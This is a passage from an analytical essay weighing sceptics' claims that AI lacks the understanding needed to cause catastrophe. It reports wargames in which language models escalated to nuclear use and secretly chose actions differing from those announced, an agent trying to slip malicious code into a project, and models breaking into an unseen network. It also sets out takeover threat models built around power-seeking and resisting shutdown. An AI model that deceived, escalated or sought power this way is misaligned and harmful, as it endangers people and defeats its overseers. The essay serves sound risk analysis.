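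In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them only as verbal descriptions. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, without telling the opponent that it was accidental.

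The table shows how often each model reached a given level of escalation or went beyond it.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may include some games in which a model threatened a strategic attack without firing anything, because such a threat ranks above tactical use. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents, after choosing very aggressive actions. In one of these games, it had ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

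No model ever chose any of the eight actions, out of 30, that involved a concession. Models under pressure sometimes became less violent, but the most accommodating action any of them took was to return to the starting position. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side comply.

The models predicted each other fairly well until circumstances changed. On an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points in games without a deadline. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in those games, but it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, and opponents that had come to rely on its restraint lost. Before one such attack, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, yet it predicted only another threat. Sceptics would expect this weakness, since Gemini identified the danger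 but did not work out its consequences, but in this setting poor prediction led to more destruction.

The results don't show how a government would behave. No people played the game, so we don't know whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. Every game produced a winner, which a real nuclear war might not. Payne acknowledges he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario.

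Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found more restraint in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, where models gave a single recommendation instead of playing through a whole crisis. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered every version of every scenario five times, choosing from a fixed list of responses shown in random order. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

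A small risk per decision adds up over a long crisis. A model that recommended nuclear use 2% of the time would have a 28% chance of doing so at least once in 16 decisions, about the length of Payne's average game. The advice also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked once could not know that the next answer might be different.

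Neither study tested whether leaders would follow such advice, so they don't show how likely this route is. It could plausibly end in catastrophe, though, because the weapons already exist and armed forces would carry out the order. The AI would not have to defeat any opposition, and nobody would have to plan the catastrophe. Stanislav Petrov rejected a false warning in 1983, but he had a reason to distrust his system, and a model that explains its advice fluently may be harder to doubt.

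The claim that a catastrophe needs an AI planner is therefore false in general. It is much more convincing for an AI system that tries to take control on its own, which is the case most sceptics have in mind.

### What a system would need to take power

Carlsmith sets out three conditions that an AI system would have to meet before its pursuit of power could threaten humanity. It must have advanced capabilities, meaning that it outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, research, persuasion or military strategy. It must engage in agentic planning, meaning that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And it must have strategic awareness, meaning that this model represents reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or losing power over people.

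All three conditions concern what a system does. Carlsmith says the system can use any algorithm, as long as what it does is close enough to planning that we can predict its behaviour on that basis. It doesn't need consciousness, a single lifelong goal or even a single body of software, since many simpler systems working together could qualify. By this standard AlphaGo is a planner, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan is not necessarily planning, because it may not have chosen the words to bring about any result.

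To test for strategic awareness, he suggests asking whether a system's models let it work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it got more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system should also use those same models when it makes plans. Today's LLMs can discuss both questions at length. It is less clear that they would use what they know in a plan, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could correctly answer questions about characters' false beliefs far more often than it could bring those beliefs about.

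Carlsmith therefore accepts a good deal of what the sceptics say about prediction. He was unsure whether anyone would be able to build such systems soon, and put the chance at 65% by 2070. In 2021 he estimated the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

But he requires less accuracy than the sceptics do. A system that seeks power has to predict what affects its power, and it can be wrong about nearly everything else. How accurate it must be also depends on its opponents. If human affairs are as unpredictable as Landgrebe and Smith believe, the people trying to stop the system will predict badly too. The side with the slightly better model may then win, or the side that can act faster if both models are equally poor.

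### The shift between two kinds of understanding

The sceptics' argument works only if "understanding" means functional understanding throughout, because functional understanding includes accurate prediction. But several defenders of the argument claim that AI lacks understanding for reasons that concern inner understanding.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, argue that a sentence means something because a person intends something by it. They say that writing it down preserves only the arrangement of symbols, and that an LLM learns only patterns in those arrangements. They cite Searle in support and add that machines will never have a will or consciousness. If they are right, a model doesn't understand the word "missile" as a person does. But this doesn't show that the model will mispredict what happens when somebody launches one. Their own example of a mechanical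 theorem prover proves theorems correctly, although they say nobody thinks it understands its formulas.

Saba makes the same shift. He says a superintelligent entity would need beliefs, desires and intentions, and would have to be conscious of them. He then says an LLM cannot tell whether it has completed a step, because it only multiplies and adds. But arithmetic can be enough to check whether a condition has been met, as when a spreadsheet flags an overdrawn account.

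LeCun mostly avoids this mistake, because he argues that LLMs cannot predict the physical world well enough, which is a claim about functional understanding that experiments can test. In Seoul he said that current AI merely reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception matters a lot when assessing danger, because an attack on a computer network relies mostly on software.

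### Can a machine predict what it has never seen?

Landgrebe and Smith's recent work also contains an argument about prediction that relies on ergodicity, not on meaning or consciousness. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate how the two averages can differ with a gamble devised by Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability.

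The average result of one round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5%. But a player who wins half her rounds multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% per round. If many players start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth will in theory be about $13,000, because a few become very rich. The typical player will have about 50 cents, so advice based only on the average would badly mislead her.

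An attempt to seize power happens only once, like one player's run, so the example is a fair warning against trusting past averages. But a person or program that knows the rules can handle the gamble easily. If the player stakes only a quarter of her money each time, a win multiplies her wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, so one of each leaves her about 1% richer. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such simple cases can be modelled, but say that real complex systems are different because they have no stable rules to find.

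They apply this to machine learning. Training adjusts a model until it makes few errors on past examples, in the hope that it will make equally few on new ones. This hope is statistically justified when the new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up in the same proportions. People keep behaving in new ways, so the distribution keeps shifting, and a low error rate in training doesn't guarantee a low error rate later.

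The lack of a guarantee does not mean that the model will fail. Drivers who learned in London have no guarantee of coping with the roads in Rome, but most manage. Landgrebe and Smith nevertheless predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences absent from their training material. They base this partly on OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. OpenAI found that some models could reproduce solutions they had seen in training. On a newer test with private code, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with over 70% on the old one, although the new tasks were also harder.

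Landgrebe and Smith's prediction is hard to reconcile with results from later in 2026. The Astra models broke into a network they had never seen, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the network ran on familiar kinds of software and that the games were simple and stable. That defence is reasonable, but if they take every success as evidence that the task was familiar, no result could count against them. They do describe a test that could, which uses constantly renewed material that developers have not trained on and cannot optimise for. They also admit that flawed benchmarks do not show that general machine intelligence is impossible.

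There are good answers to people who think they can prove that a machine could match human intelligence. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range, but this does not mean that training will find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function. A computer could in principle simulate a brain, but somebody would have to measure the initial state of about 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles.

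But a dangerous machine would not need to copy a brain. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they say that the brain responds well to unprecedented situations without preparation. Natural selection built that ability without a mathematical model of complex systems, so the lack of a complete model can't by itself rule it out elsewhere. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten adds that the brain does much more than produce intelligence, and that nobody knows how much of it a machine would have to reproduce. In their reply on language, Landgrebe and Smith compare a machine's partial imitation of the mind to a weather forecast's partial imitation of the weather. A partial imitation can still be good enough to act on, since people plan voyages and battles around weather forecasts.

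### How much understanding would be enough?

If the sceptics mean inner understanding, they may be right that AI has none, but AI could still predict well without it. If they mean functional understanding, their argument is coherent but depends on what AI systems can do, so a new system may refute it. The world-model theorem weakens this second version further, because any system that becomes competent at enough long goals will have a world model, whether or not anyone calls that understanding.

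Their best answer is that functional understanding comes in degrees, and that defeating organised human opposition may take far more of it than present systems have. Some of the evidence supports this. Amateurs can beat a superhuman Go program once they know its blind spot, and a single maintainer stopped the agent that tried to slip malicious code into his project. The best cyber results and the longest time horizons come from tests in which nobody fought back. A takeover would also involve armies, factories and governments, and an agent could learn very little about these by practising on software.

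People also learn from failed attempts. A plan to take control might require a system to win 20 confrontations, with a 90% chance of winning each one, and fail after a single defeat. That plan would have about a 12% chance of success. If 20 systems tried it separately and people learned nothing, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 93%. But if people learned enough from each failure to halve the next system's chance, the chance that any system succeeded would never rise above about 22%, however many tried.

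The outcome then depends on whether people survive the early failures and respond to them. Koçak and colleagues find a similar question behind the disagreement between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The two agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. Yampolskiy correctly points out that nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe, but LeCun can answer that many smaller failures would probably come first.

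The sceptics' answer is plausible, but it is a forecast. They have not said how much understanding would be enough, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. Testers could start by running agents against skilled defenders who are free to change the network and mislead the attacker. If the agents then succeeded far less often, that would be good evidence that understanding still limits them. Otherwise, the sceptics' case would be much weaker.

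How much an AI system needs to understand to cause a catastrophe also depends on what people have already given it. A system that starts with nothing has to acquire money, computers and allies without alarming anyone, which takes a long and delicate plan. One that already runs a country's power stations or filters its military warnings could skip most of that plan.
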